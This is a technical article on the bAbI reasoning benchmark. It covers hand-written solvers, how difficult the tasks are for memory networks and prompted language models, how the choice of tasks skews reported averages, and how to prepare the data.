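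### What the hand-built solvers establish

The title of the 2015 paper presents the tasks as a step towards "AI-complete" question answering, which would require general human-level intelligence. Lee and colleagues infer that the suite may be considerably simpler than this. If one inference pattern governs eighteen tasks, passing them all is much weaker evidence of varied reasoning than passing eighteen tasks that each need a different pattern. Lee and colleagues warn against judging a network's capacity by its bAbI results alone and recommend harder tasks with several relations.

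Yang and colleagues' system uses the language model GPT-3 to translate each sentence into a logical fact, then computes the answer with hand-written logic rules. One set of rules about events over time serves thirteen tasks (1–3, 6–14 and 19). Rules about location and action serve Tasks 4, 17 and 19, and the other five tasks need only simple rules for reading the answer off the facts. The system disagreed with the answer key on two questions, both ambiguous. In *SQuARE*, Basu, Varanasi and colleagues (2020) reached 100% on the five tasks they tried (1, 2, 3, 4 and 17) without any training. Their program takes the meanings of verbs from VerbNet, an online lexicon, and adds hand-written common-sense rules.

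Hammer's demonstration is weaker evidence because he translated the 2015 paper's example stories into NARS notation himself, supplied background rules where needed and ran only those examples. In the counting example, Daniel ends up with two objects, but the program answered "one" and named the football, which Daniel had dropped. Hammer accepts this answer as meaning "at least one".

Weston and colleagues objected that hand-written rules miss the purpose of tasks meant to test learning, and the objection applies to solvers of this sort. They added in the 2015 paper that hand-coding is not straightforward, since a system with hand-built features and standard language tools failed nine tasks. Later solvers have made this second point outdated, but the objection about learning still holds. Lee and colleagues wrote the transitivity rule into their program, so their result doesn't show how hard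 it is to learn the rule from a thousand questions. Some of these simple rules were very hard for the 2015 networks to learn.

The two arguments are therefore compatible. The solvers show that the reasoning behind a correct answer is short and that a few rules cover most of the suite, so a perfect score by any person or system cannot be evidence of more than that. The reply by Weston and colleagues shows that the tasks can still be a good test of learning. That defence applies only where learning takes place, so it does not justify prompting a pretrained model and reading the score as a measure of general reasoning.

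Mitra and Baral's system is partly hand-coded and partly learned. It starts with a parser trained on other text, templates for the rules it may learn and two general axioms. Under these axioms, a property holds once an event starts it and continues to hold until another event ends it. The system learns from the training questions which events start and end each property. For Task 8, it learns that a person starts carrying an object by grabbing or taking it and stops by leaving it. It creates the negative examples it needs by assuming that every answer is complete. If the answer is that Mary is carrying a football, the system assumes she is carrying nothing else.

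Mitra and Baral report that the system excels at every task except one. The system learns, but its axioms already contain much of what a neural network would have to discover, above all that things stay as they are until something changes them. In *Incremental and Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Mutually Distinct Examples* (2018), a successor that reuses the same templates learns all the knowledge it needs from the 1,000 examples of a task. The results table marks some tasks as requiring no training, presumably because the supplied knowledge is enough to answer them. *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* pairs a similar rule learner with a language model. The researchers also intervened by hand there, removing recursion (rules that refer back to themselves) from the program the system had learned for Task 17.

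## How difficulty varies across the tasks

The bAbI release does not label its tasks or questions by difficulty, and neither does its entry in the catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library. The task numbers do not indicate difficulty either, since most systems score far lower on Task 3 than on Task 20. Weston and colleagues call Task 2 harder than Task 1, but they do not rank all twenty tasks.

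People who generate new data can make two of the tasks harder. According to *bAbI tasks*, they can set the route length in Task 19 and the number of "decoys" (locations off the route), as long as the two add up to five or less. Task 18 allows up to five size comparisons. These settings do not affect the official files, whose difficulty researchers judge either from properties of the stories and answers or from the results of particular systems.

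### Supporting facts, story length and guessing

The number of supporting facts and the length of the story usually serve in place of a difficulty label. Tamari and colleagues give averages for twelve tasks, and *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024) gives the range of story lengths for the first ten. The table combines these figures.

| Task | Statements, average | Statements, range | Supporting facts |
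|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2–10 | 1 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 2–68 | 2 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 4–320 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 2–126 | 1 |
| 6 | 6.3 | 2–26 | 1 |
| 7 | 8.7 | 2–52 | 1–10, average 2.3 |
| 8 | 8.8 | 2–50 | 1–8, average 1.9 |
| 9 | 6 | 2–10 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 2–10 | 1 |

The averages evidently count the statements that come before a question. A full Task 1 story has ten statements, but its questions come after two, four, six, eight and ten of them, an average of six. The maximum of 320 for Task 3 is higher than the 229 sentences reported elsewhere, possibly because the two figures come from different releases.

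The number of supporting facts and the number of distractors both rise from Task 1 to Task 3. In Task 1, five of the six statements before an average question are distractors, and in Task 3 about 49 of 52 are. A system could do worse on Task 3 because of the longer chain of facts, the additional distractors, or both. Weston and colleagues suggest separating memory from reasoning by generating stories in which the supporting facts are closer to the question.

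*Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* describes difficulty as growing with the number of statements before the question. This may hold within a task, but it doesn't explain the differences between tasks well. Task 4 has the shortest stories of the ten, yet several systems do badly on it. Tamari and colleagues propose that difficulty depends mainly on the number of supporting facts and the kinds of events and language in them.

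Accuracy also depends on how easy it is to guess. The answer to a Task 1 question is one of six rooms, and according to Kuratov and colleagues the most common room is correct 18.7% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would score between 17.7% and 21.5% on each of Tasks 1 to 5. The only answers in Tasks 6, 9, 17 and 18 are "yes" and "no", so guessing gets about half of the questions right. In Task 19 the first step can go in four directions and the second in three, since turning back would be pointless, so there are twelve possible routes and a random guess is right about 8% of the time.

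To compare tasks with different guessing rates, one can compute how much of the distance between guessing and a perfect score a system has covered. If *a* is its accuracy and *g* the guessing rate, this is

(a − g) / (1 − g).

The best system in the 2015 paper scored 65% on Task 17, where guessing scores 50%, and 36% on Task 19, where guessing scores 8%. On both tasks, it covered about 30% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score. The large gap in raw accuracy came from the number of possible answers.

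### The experiment of 2015

Weston and colleagues gave each system 1,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions per task, all in English. They counted a task as passed at 95% accuracy and acknowledged that both the threshold and the number of training questions were arbitrary. They compared four kinds of system:

- The N-gram classifier collects the short word sequences in all statements that share a word with the question. It then predicts a one-word answer from them with a linear formula. It trains on answers only.
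- The LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the story word by word, updating a fixed-size internal state, and gives its answer after the question. It also trains on answers only.
- The structured SVM (support vector machine) uses existing English tools that link pronouns to names and label who did what to whom. It trains on the marked supporting facts and searches for the best combination of up to three statements.
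- The memory network also trains on the marked supporting facts. Weston and colleagues tested the original 2014 design and several extensions.

The table shows test accuracy in percent. The "extended" column is for the memory network with all the extensions in the main comparison. The next column gives the number of training questions this network needed to reach 95%, and the last gives its accuracy after joint training on all twenty tasks.

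| Task | N-gram | LSTM | SVM | Memory network | Extended | Questions needed | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 250 | 100 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 74 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 3 | 7 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 100 | 500 | 98 |
| 4 | 50 | 61 | 98 | 71 | 100 | 500 | 80 |
| 5 | 20 | 70 | 83 | 83 | 98 | 1,000 | 99 |
| 6 | 49 | 48 | 99 | 47 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 7 | 52 | 49 | 69 | 68 | 85 | 10,000 | 86 |
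| 8 | 40 | 45 | 70 | 77 | 91 | 5,000 | 93 |
| 9 | 62 | 64 | 100 | 65 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| 10 | 45 | 44 | 99 | 59 | 98 | 1,000 | 98 |
| 11 | 29 | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 250 | 100 |
| 12 | 9 | 74 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 250 | 100 |
| 13 | 26 | 94 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 250 | 100 |
| 14 | 19 | 27 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 500 | 99 |
| 15 | 20 | 21 | 96 | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 43 | 23 | 24 | 27 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
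| 17 | 46 | 51 | 61 | 54 | 65 | over 10,000 | 72 |
| 18 | 52 | 52 | 62 | 57 | 95 | 1,000 | 93 |
| 19 | 0 | 8 | 49 | 0 | 36 | over 10,000 | 19 |
| 20 | 76 | 91 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 250 | 100 |
| Mean | 34 | 49 | 79 | 75 | 93 | | 92 |

The N-gram classifier and the LSTM passed no task. On the yes-or-no Tasks 6, 17 and 18, both scored between 46% and 52%, about what guessing would give. The LSTM did much better on Tasks 11 to 13 than on Task 1, although the later tasks add pronouns and joint subjects to the same kind of story. This is probably because the most recently mentioned room is more often the right answer in them. Consecutive statements in Tasks 11 and 13 are about the same people, and a single statement in Tasks 12 and 13 gives the location of two people.

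The SVM passed eleven tasks, including Tasks 6, 9 and 10, which the original memory network failed. It did badly on tasks that required it to pick out several statements at once. Weston and colleagues attribute this to the number of combinations to rank. A story of 52 statements contains 22,100 possible sets of three, although the SVM discards many of them by requiring shared words. Its search over combinations seems to have helped on Task 19, where its 49% was the best score of any system.

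### How the two-hop memory network answers a question

Let *q* be the question and *m* any stored statement. The original memory network makes its two hops and then answers:

1. It takes as f₁ the statement *m* with the highest score s(q, m).
2. It takes as f₂ the statement *m* with the highest score s([q, f₁], m), where the square brackets mean that the question and the first statement count together.
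3. It answers with the word *w* that has the highest score s′([q, f₁, f₂], w).

The functions s and s′ have the same form but separate learned numbers:

s(x, y) = Φx(x)ᵀ Uᵀ U Φy(y).

Here Φx and Φy turn a text into a list of word counts, called a bag of words because it ignores word order. Multiplying the counts by the matrix U adds up the learned vectors of the words, and the score is the dot product of the two sums. Each word has three vectors, one for when it occurs in the question, one for a statement the network has already found, and one for the candidate being compared.

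In the Task 2 story about Mary and the football, the statements that Mary went to the garden and that she went to the office match her name equally well on the second hop, so the network also needs their order. Weston and colleagues add features that mark which of two statements is older.

This design succeeds on Task 2, but three of its limits each account for a failure elsewhere.

Task 3 needs three supporting facts, but the network stops after two, and it scored 20%, about the rate for guessing. Weston and colleagues added a special "stop" statement to the memory, so that the network keeps retrieving facts until it picks that statement, up to a limit of ten hops. With this change alone it reached 100% on Task 3 and on Task 16, which also needs more than two facts. A similar "stop" word let it give answers of several words, which Tasks 8 and 19 require.

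The network scored 71% on task 4 because it represented text as a bag of words. Two questions that differ only in word order have identical word counts, so every statement got the same score for both and the network had to give them the same answer. Adding sequences of up to three words to the counts let the network tell such questions apart and raised its accuracy to 100%.

For Task 6, the problem is that the formula only adds. The amount by which "yes" outscores "no" is a number that depends on the question plus a number that depends on the supporting fact. (The second statement the network retrieves has no useful information here.) Let *a* and *b* be the contributions of the questions "Is John in the kitchen?" and "Is John in the office?", and let *c* and *d* be those of the facts "John went to the kitchen" and "John went to the office". To answer all four combinations correctly, the network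 needs

a + c > 0 and b + d > 0 for the two "yes" answers,

a + d < 0 and b + c < 0 for the two "no" answers.

Adding the first pair gives a + b + c + d > 0, and adding the second pair gives a + b + c + d < 0. No values can satisfy both, however much training data there is. Passing the sums through a small nonlinear network removes the restriction, because the effect of the question can then depend on the fact. This change raised the variable-hop network's score on Task 6 from 52% to 100% and brought large gains on Tasks 9 and 10.

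Some tasks combine these obstacles. Task 18 asks yes-or-no questions about statements in which word order matters. The variable-hop network scored 74% on it with word sequences, 54% with the nonlinearity and 95% with both. Across the twenty tasks, the variable number of hops raised average accuracy from 75% to 79%. The average rose further to 83% with word sequences, 87% with the nonlinearity and 93% with both.

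### Training questions needed

Most of the tasks that the extended network passed took between 100 and 500 training questions. Tasks 15 and 16, on deduction and induction, needed only 100 questions each, fewer than the 250 for Task 1. Task 8 needed 5,000 and Task 7 needed 10,000. The network was still below 95% accuracy on Tasks 17 and 19 after 10,000 questions.

These figures depend on strong supervision, in which the training data marks the sentences that support each answer. Yang and colleagues reprint results for the Query-Reduction Network, a later model trained only on answers, which scored 47% on Task 16 after 1,000 training questions. It also differs in design from the strongly supervised network, but the lack of marked sentences probably explains much of the gap.

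The variety of the training questions matters as well as their number. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* compares training a small pretrained model on repeated passes over 1,000 original questions per task with training it on the same volume of text with new names and places. The varied data gave much better results on a test set with unfamiliar names. The number of questions needed to pass a task therefore holds only for the kind of data used to measure it.

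Joint training lowered the extended network's mean accuracy only from 93% to 92%, and Weston and colleagues call the results encouragingly similar, but the number of failed tasks rose from four to seven. Accuracy dropped from 100% to 80% on Task 4 and fell just below the passing threshold on Tasks 16 and 18.

### Prompted language models on the plain stories

Kuratov and colleagues built their benchmark by hiding bAbI stories in long books, but they also tested more than thirty language models on the stories alone. Each model answered 1,000 questions per task after reading instructions and worked examples. The median accuracies for the first eight tasks, from highest to lowest, were:

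- Task 1: 99%
- Task 6: 91%
- Task 5: 80%
- Task 8: 77%
- Task 2: 64%
- Task 4: 55%
- Task 3: 38%
- Task 7: 28%

Of the twenty tasks, the paper names Tasks 7, 15 and 19 as the most difficult and Tasks 1, 5 and 10 as generally easier, although Task 6 had a higher median score than Task 5. Only GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 85% on Task 2, and no model reached 80% on Task 3. Models that scored well on the plain stories also tended to score well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects.

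The instructions for Tasks 2 and 3 stated the rules about carried and dropped objects, which the stories leave out. The models still did poorly on Task 3, so they must have struggled mostly with applying the rules over dozens of statements. An error in one of the prompt's Task 3 examples may also have lowered accuracy somewhat, because the example's answer begins "Before the kitchen" when the question was about the bedroom.

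Yang and colleagues tested GPT-3 (`text-davinci-003`) on all twenty tasks. Its average accuracy was 80.3% with few-shot prompts, which contained some example questions with answers. Accuracy rose to 86.2% with chain-of-thought prompts, in which the examples also stated the information that leads to the answer.

On Tasks 1 to 4, GPT-3's few-shot scores were within six points of the medians that Kuratov and colleagues found. On Task 7, however, GPT-3 scored 90.6%, while the median was 28%. Kuratov and colleagues describe counting as especially difficult for language models, but this gap is a reason to be cautious about that claim. General ability does not explain the gap, because GPT-3 was no stronger than the median model on Tasks 2 and 3. The prompt or the expected form of the answer, such as "two" or "2", is a more likely cause. When a model scores very low on Task 7, reading some of its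 outputs can help show whether it really can't count.

### Why the orderings disagree

The next table compares three kinds of system on the tasks where they differ most clearly. The first column repeats the extended memory network's accuracy after 1,000 questions. The last column covers the system in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, which pairs a language model with a rule learner.

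| Task | Extended memory network | GPT-3, few-shot | GPT-3, chain-of-thought | Rule learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 60.8 | 72.2 | unsolved |
| 3 | 100 | 39.6 | 54.1 | unsolved |
| 4 | 100 | 60.4 | 72.7 | 100 |
| 5 | 98 | 88.2 | 89.1 | unsolved |
| 7 | 85 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 100, with help |
| 8 | 91 | 96.2 | 97.1 | 100 |
| 15 | 100 | 57.0 | 95.0 | 100 |
| 17 | 65 | 66.0 | 70.8 | 97.8, with help |
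| 19 | 36 | 21.0 | 28.7 | 100 |

How hard a task is for the memory network depends mainly on whether its design can express the required operation. Task 3 is not very hard once the network has a third hop, because it learns which statements to retrieve from the marked supporting facts. It has no comparable way to search for a route, even with more training data.

GPT-3 was not trained on the tasks or shown which facts support each answer, and it does worst mostly on tasks that require combining separate pieces of information. Difficulty depends on more than the number of facts. Tasks 11 and 13 have two supporting facts each, like Task 2, but GPT-3 scored 93.6% and 98.4% on them. In those tasks, the fact that gives the final location comes immediately after the one that identifies the person, while in Task 2 the two facts can be far apart.

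GPT-3's score on Task 15 rose from 57% to 95% with the longer prompt, which suggests that much of its trouble came from having to answer immediately. The longer prompt gets the model to write down the intermediate step, the kind of animal in question. Writing out steps helped much less on Task 19, where the model must also choose which connections to follow.

A task is harder for the rule learner when it has more candidate rules to search. The learner solved fifteen tasks without help, with an average learning time of 40 seconds per task. These included Task 19, which needs only a few short rules. It failed on Tasks 2 and 3 because it had to learn several unstated notions together, such as being in a place and possessing an object. In Task 5, relations among a giver, a receiver and an object made the set of candidate rules too large to build in reasonable time. The researchers solved Task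 7 by adding a hand-written counting rule, and Task 17 by restricting the form of the rules.

Tasks 17 and 19 are hard for both the memory network and GPT-3, but no task is hard for every kind of system. The difficulty ranking of the tasks for one kind of system is a poor predictor of the ranking for another.

### More recent results

The GPT-3 and BABILong results come from models released up to 2024. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so these percentages should not be treated as limits for current ones. Small models can still do poorly. In *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, from 2025, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 54.9% overall before further training, with five worked examples in the prompt.

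Recent studies also include selected tasks in larger evaluations. *Voltic* (2026), a study of memory in recurrent networks, uses Tasks 1 to 3 to test reasoning over short texts. It uses 100 questions per task at each of three text lengths and averages the nine accuracies. One length is the story without background text. Even so, a Task 3 example at that length can reach 1,252 tokens (words or pieces of words) with its instructions, more than any example in the set with a nominal length of 1,000.

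An average over these tasks can hide large differences between them. The median models of Kuratov and colleagues scored 99%, 64% and 38% on the three tasks with plain stories, an average of 67%. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so an apparent difference between two tasks or two models may be due to chance.

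## Choosing which tasks to run

The order of difficulty varies with the kind of system, and the choice of tasks alone can raise or lower a reported score. Some evaluations have used all twenty tasks, and others only twelve, five, two or one.

### The instruction to run all twenty

Weston and colleagues ask researchers to evaluate a single model on all the tasks, "not tuning per task". A "single model" could mean one design, trained afresh for each task, or one trained network that answers the questions of all twenty. The main comparison in the 2015 paper uses the first meaning and gives joint training as an extra column. *Universal Transformers* (2018) uses the second and equates the original idea with joint training. The choice affects the results, since joint training raised the number of tasks the extended memory network failed from four to seven.

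Weston and colleagues say that the set of twenty tasks is not definitive and that they chose the tasks to cover a variety of skills. A fixed list still has a practical advantage, because researchers cannot drop the tasks their own system does badly on.

*Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks* (2016) reports two numbers for the full suite, the average error over all tasks and the number of tasks with an error above 5%. The second number is necessary because an average can hide a complete failure. *A Framework for Inference Inspired by Human Memory Mechanisms* (2023) gives a clear example. Its model trained jointly on the 10k version, in ten separate runs. It passed nineteen tasks in every run, but its error on Task 16 averaged 47.9%. Spread over twenty tasks, this failure adds only

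47.9 / 20 = 2.4 points

to the average error. A selection without Task 16 would have shown a model with no failures at all. The 2015 results would even have seemed to justify leaving it out, since the extended memory network needed only 100 training questions to pass it.

### Selections that follow from the system

In *Towards Neural Network-based Reasoning*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2015) used only Tasks 17 and 19, which they call the "two most challenging tasks", to test the reasoning ability of their network, Neural Reasoner. The choice is reasonable in that the best networks of the time had the most room to improve on these tasks.

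Testing on the two hardest tasks also suits the design of Neural Reasoner, which picks each answer from a fixed list. That works for "yes" and "no" and for the twelve routes of Task 19. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the network cannot directly solve tasks such as Task 1, where they see the candidate answers as changing from story to story, and they sketch a different scoring function for these. (In the released data the answer to Task 1 is always one of the same six rooms, so a fixed list would probably work.) A good score on the two hardest tasks therefore does not imply that the system can do the easy ones.

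Basu and colleagues ran their hand-written solver, SQuARE, on Tasks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 17. They chose bAbI because its simple sentences let them concentrate on representing knowledge and reasoning with it. That reason also applies to the other fifteen tasks, which they leave to future work. The five successes overlap, because SQuARE uses its solution to Task 1 to help solve Task 2.

The system in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* left Tasks 2, 3 and 5 unsolved. The paper reports these failures, but compares accuracy with two earlier systems only on the seventeen solved tasks. On those tasks, the new system is slightly ahead of Mitra and Baral's, averaging 99.9% to their 99.6%. Over all twenty, it would be well behind their 99.7%, averaging 84.9% if the unsolved tasks counted as zero, or about 88% if it guessed the most common answer on them.

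### Selections by answer format

Many question-answering models are extractive, meaning they answer by marking a stretch of the text, called a span. They can answer "Where is Mary?" by marking "office", but they have nothing to mark when the answer is "two" or "maybe".

*Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) therefore uses the eleven tasks that convert to this format without loss, Tasks 1 to 5 and 11 to 16. The paper checks whether bAbI ranks models in the same order as tests that people wrote, so every model has to be able to run on the tasks. It uses only 900 training questions per task, because with 9,000 nearly every model does almost perfectly on almost every task.

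The answer format is a sound technical reason to leave tasks out, but doing so means the test no longer covers yes-or-no questions, counting, lists or routes. The eleven tasks also happen to exclude all four that the extended memory network failed (7, 8, 17 and 19).

### Selections by skill

Tamari and colleagues study story understanding, which they treat as keeping track of a changing situation. They use Tasks 1 to 3 and 5 to 13, in which people move about and, in some tasks, handle objects. They leave Tasks 14 and 20, on time expressions and motives, for later work. They test models that can generate answers, such as T5, on all twelve tasks, and models that can only answer with a span of the text on seven of them (1, 2, 3, 5, 11, 12 and 13).

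Other researchers want to vary only the number of facts that a system must combine. To study how well language models use long inputs, Kuratov and colleagues use Tasks 1 to 3 in this way. *Can Memory-Augmented Language Models Generalize on Reasoning-in-a-Haystack Tasks?* (2025) trains models on Tasks 1 and 2, on the grounds that both involve chaining facts. This is true of Task 2 but hardly of Task 1, where one statement gives the answer.

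Kuratov and colleagues average Tasks 1 to 5 for their headline figure, although Tasks 4 and 5 test different skills from the first three. The appendix gives separate results for each of the five, which are more useful than the average for finding out what a model cannot do. Their headline figure leaves out the three tasks they name as hardest for language models (7, 15 and 19).

### How general evaluations of language models choose

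*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) includes bAbI as a reasoning test within a much broader evaluation. Its description of bAbI mentions only stories about characters and items in a house, but its data preparation also covers Task 19.

A preparation script for a copy of the data on Hugging Face left out Task 20 by mistake. It selected the tasks with `range(1, 20)`, which in Python stops at 19. The user RawthiL corrected this to `range(1, 21)` in a change titled *Fix*. The script lists HELM's code as its source, so it is worth checking the same line there before comparing results with HELM's. In the 2015 results, leaving out Task 20 would lower the LSTM's average from 49.2% to 47.0%.

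Several evaluations use only the deduction and induction tasks. *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (2023) uses Task 15 for deduction and Task 16 for induction, and its prompts tell the model which kind of reasoning to use. *Quantifying the Capabilities of LLMs across Scale and Precision* (2024) uses thirty questions from Task 16 because the task can "test the ability to induce rules from a set of examples". *Selection-Inference* (2022), which has a language model alternate between selecting facts and drawing a conclusion from them, uses Tasks 15 and 16 but also Tasks 1 to 3. On Task 16, it also tries forming a rule and applying it in separate steps, so that readers can see which facts led to the rule.

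The names of these two tasks are a weak reason for choosing them, because Task 16 usually requires no more than copying the color of another animal of the same kind. *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024) shows how little the label guarantees. It measures inductive reasoning with thirty questions from Task 16 and thirty from CLUTRR, a set of stories about family relationships:

| Model | Task 16 | CLUTRR |
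|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| GPT-4 | 28 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 30 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

Anyone who ran only Task 16 would have concluded that GPT-4o's inductive reasoning was perfect. The labels are also easy to confuse. *A Survey of Useful LLM Evaluation* (2024) reverses the official names, listing Task 15 as a test of induction and Task 16 as a test of deduction. A report should therefore give the task numbers.

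Thirty questions are also too few to show that a model has passed a task. A model with a true accuracy of *p* answers all thirty correctly with probability *p*³⁰. For *p* = 0.95 this is 0.21, so a model exactly at the pass threshold would get a perfect score about one time in five. Showing at the usual 5% significance level that the true accuracy is above 95% takes 59 correct answers in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. With 100 questions, the model can make at most one mistake.

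### How the selection changes the average

The 2015 results include a score on every task, so they show what each selection would have done to the same systems. The extended memory network's twenty scores add up to 1,867, those for Tasks 1 to 5 to 498, and those for Tasks 17 and 19 to 101. Its averages are

1,867 / 20 = 93.4, 498 / 5 = 99.6 and 101 / 2 = 50.5.

The table gives the average accuracy in percent for this network and two other systems from the same experiment.

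| Tasks | LSTM | SVM | Extended memory network | Tasks the network passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twenty | 49.2 | 79.5 | 93.4 | 16 of 20 |
| All except 2, 3 and 5 | 51.4 | 83.2 | 92.3 | 13 of 17 |
| 1–3 and 5–13 | 54.2 | 83.8 | 97.7 | 10 of 12 |
| 1–5 and 11–16 | 48.4 | 80.5 | 99.7 | 11 of 11 |
| 1–5 | 44.2 | 74.2 | 99.6 | 5 of 5 |
| 1–4 and 17 | 40.4 | 69.8 | 93.0 | 4 of 5 |
| 1–3, 15 and 16 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 100 | 5 of 5 |
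| 15 and 16 | 22.0 | 60.0 | 100 | 2 of 2 |
| 17 and 19 | 29.5 | 55.0 | 50.5 | 0 of 2 |

The same network can pass every task or none, depending on which tasks are selected. The ranking of the systems can also change. The SVM is about 14 points behind the network on the full suite but ahead of it on Tasks 17 and 19, because it scores better on finding routes. The LSTM's 29.5% on those two tasks is about the same as the 29% expected from guessing. The network's average on SQuARE's five tasks is close to its average on the full suite, but only by coincidence, because one failure in five tasks lowers the average about as much as four failures in twenty.

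A selection of tasks that is easy for one kind of system can be hard for another. The memory network's average is six points higher on Tasks 1 to 5 than on all twenty tasks. In tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-3 with few-shot prompts averaged 80.3% on all twenty but only about 69% on the first five. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount therefore cannot turn a score on Tasks 1 to 5 into an estimate for the whole suite.

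Published averages are worth recomputing from the individual scores. The 2015 paper gives the original memory network a mean of 75%, but the twenty scores printed for it average 70%.

### Which tasks to run for which purpose

Each selection below is defensible for its purpose if the researcher chooses the tasks before seeing any results and reports a score for each one.

| Purpose | Tasks | What remains untested | What to disclose |
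|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a new architecture | All twenty | Unfamiliar words and new combinations of skills | Number of training questions, type of supervision, joint or separate training, number of runs and whether the score is the best or the average |
| Testing state tracking | 1–3 and 5–13 | Time expressions, motives, and where people are when one hands an object to another | Any task left out because the model cannot produce that kind of answer |
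| Testing spatial reasoning | 4, 17 and 19 | Distances, and routes of more than two steps | The guessing rate for each task, the number of training questions, and whether the prompt explains that "above" means exactly above |
| Quick check of a language model | 1, 2, 3, 7, 15 and 19 | Negation, uncertainty, pronouns and relative position | The full prompt, the number of questions, and whether the model could write out its steps |

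A developer debugging a model can start with Tasks 3, 4, 6 and 8. Each exposed a different limit of the original memory network, so a failure on one suggests where to look first. The developer should still run the complete suite before reporting any result, because a new design may fail somewhere unexpected, as the 2023 model did on Task 16.

**State tracking.** The seven span tasks are a poor substitute for the full twelve, since they contain no negation, uncertainty, counting or lists. Even the full twelve don't test whether a system infers that two people are in the same place when one gives the other an object. Tamari and colleagues point out that the two tasks with such events, 5 and 7, never ask where the people are.

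It makes sense to group Tasks 4, 17 and 19 as tests of spatial reasoning, because Yang and colleagues' solver uses the same rules about location for all three. Task 18 also concerns physical objects, but it only requires putting sizes in order. The scores on Tasks 4, 17 and 19 should be kept separate, because including Task 4 raises the memory network's average from 50.5% to 67% without showing anything new about its ability to find a route. Running only Tasks 17 and 19 is also acceptable as a way to show that a method overcomes a known weakness, if the claim is limited to that weakness.

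A quick check can use Tasks 1, 2, 3, 7, 15 and 19. Task 1 serves as a control. If a capable language model does badly on it, the most likely cause is the prompt or the scoring. Tasks 2 and 3 require the model to combine more facts, and Kuratov and colleagues found Tasks 7, 15 and 19 the hardest for language models. They also publish ready-made sets of 100 and 1,000 questions per task, including versions without background text. With the smaller set, the six tasks come to 600 questions, which is enough to notice a serious weakness but too few to rank two models whose scores are a few points apart.

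## Preparing the data and scoring the answers

Two groups can run the same model on the same tasks and publish different scores because they trained on different amounts of data, accepted different forms of answer, or picked different runs to report. It is best to settle these choices before the first experiment.

### Releases and splits

Version 1.2 of the data introduced a fixed split into training, validation and test sets. Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018) used this split to train a neural network on bAbI in *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*. Hugging Face offers the release in eight configurations: the 1k and 10k versions of the English, Hindi and shuffled forms, and both sizes of the English form with a validation set. For example, type `en-valid-10k` and task `qa1` load Task 1 with 10,000 questions and a validation set.

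Size figures in catalogues can mislead because they usually count stories rather than questions. thomlake likewise lists 200 training and 200 test "instances" for Task 1, but each instance is a story with five questions, so each set has 1,000 questions. The number of questions per story varies by task, as this table for the English data shows.

| Task | Training stories, 1k | Training stories, 10k | Test stories | Questions per story |
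|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 and 5–14 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 | 5 |
| 4, 16 and 19 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 15 | 250 | 2,500 | 250 | 4 |
| 17 | 125 | 1,250 | 125 | 8 |
| 18 | 198 | 1,978 | 199 | about 5 |
| 20 | 94 | 933 | 93 | about 11 |

If a researcher counts each story as one example, testing on "the first 100 examples" of each test set means using 100 questions for Task 4 but all 1,000 for Task 20, which has only 93 test stories.

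The validation set is 10% of the training data, held out so that researchers can choose settings and decide when to stop training before they use the test set. This leaves about 900 training and 100 validation questions in the 1k version, and about 9,000 and 1,000 in the 10k version. The counts are approximate because the split keeps stories whole. In Task 20, for example, nine stories go to validation, with 96 questions in one repackaged copy. The Hindi and shuffled forms require a new split, which should also keep stories whole so that questions about the same statements don't end up in both sets.

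A validation set of 100 questions is too small to distinguish two settings whose accuracies differ by a point or two, because the margin of error at an accuracy near 95% is about four points either way. Weston and colleagues had no validation set and chose the learning rate and other settings using the training data.

The 1k and 10k versions share the same test set of 1,000 questions per task, so their scores are on the same scale. In 2015, Weston and colleagues described the open problem as finding a general method that passes the tasks from answers alone, with 1,000 training questions or fewer. A model that needs 10,000 has solved an easier problem. The extra data can raise scores a lot. Lee and colleagues quote results in which Neural Reasoner's score rose from 66.4% to 97.9% on Task 17 and from 17.3% to 87.0% on Task 19 with ten times the training data.

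### Building the input for each question

A data file mixes statements and questions, so a script has to turn each question into a separate item. Each item's input should contain the question, every statement above it and nothing else. Schlag and Schmidhuber follow this rule, showing each statement once and then the question.

In the Task 1 story on the Hugging Face page, the question on line 3 is where Mary is, and the answer is "bathroom". On line 10 she moves to the hallway. If a script attaches the complete story to every question, a model that reads the story correctly will answer "hallway" to the question on line 3 and be marked wrong.

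The opposite mistake is to leave earlier questions and their answers in the input. The questions on lines 6 and 9 of the same story are both about where Daniel is, and both answers are "hallway". A model given line 6 with its answer could get line 9 right by copying. Repeated questions are common in other tasks too. In a Task 18 story that Lee and colleagues reprint, the question of whether the chocolate fits in the box appears twice in a row.

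### Training regime

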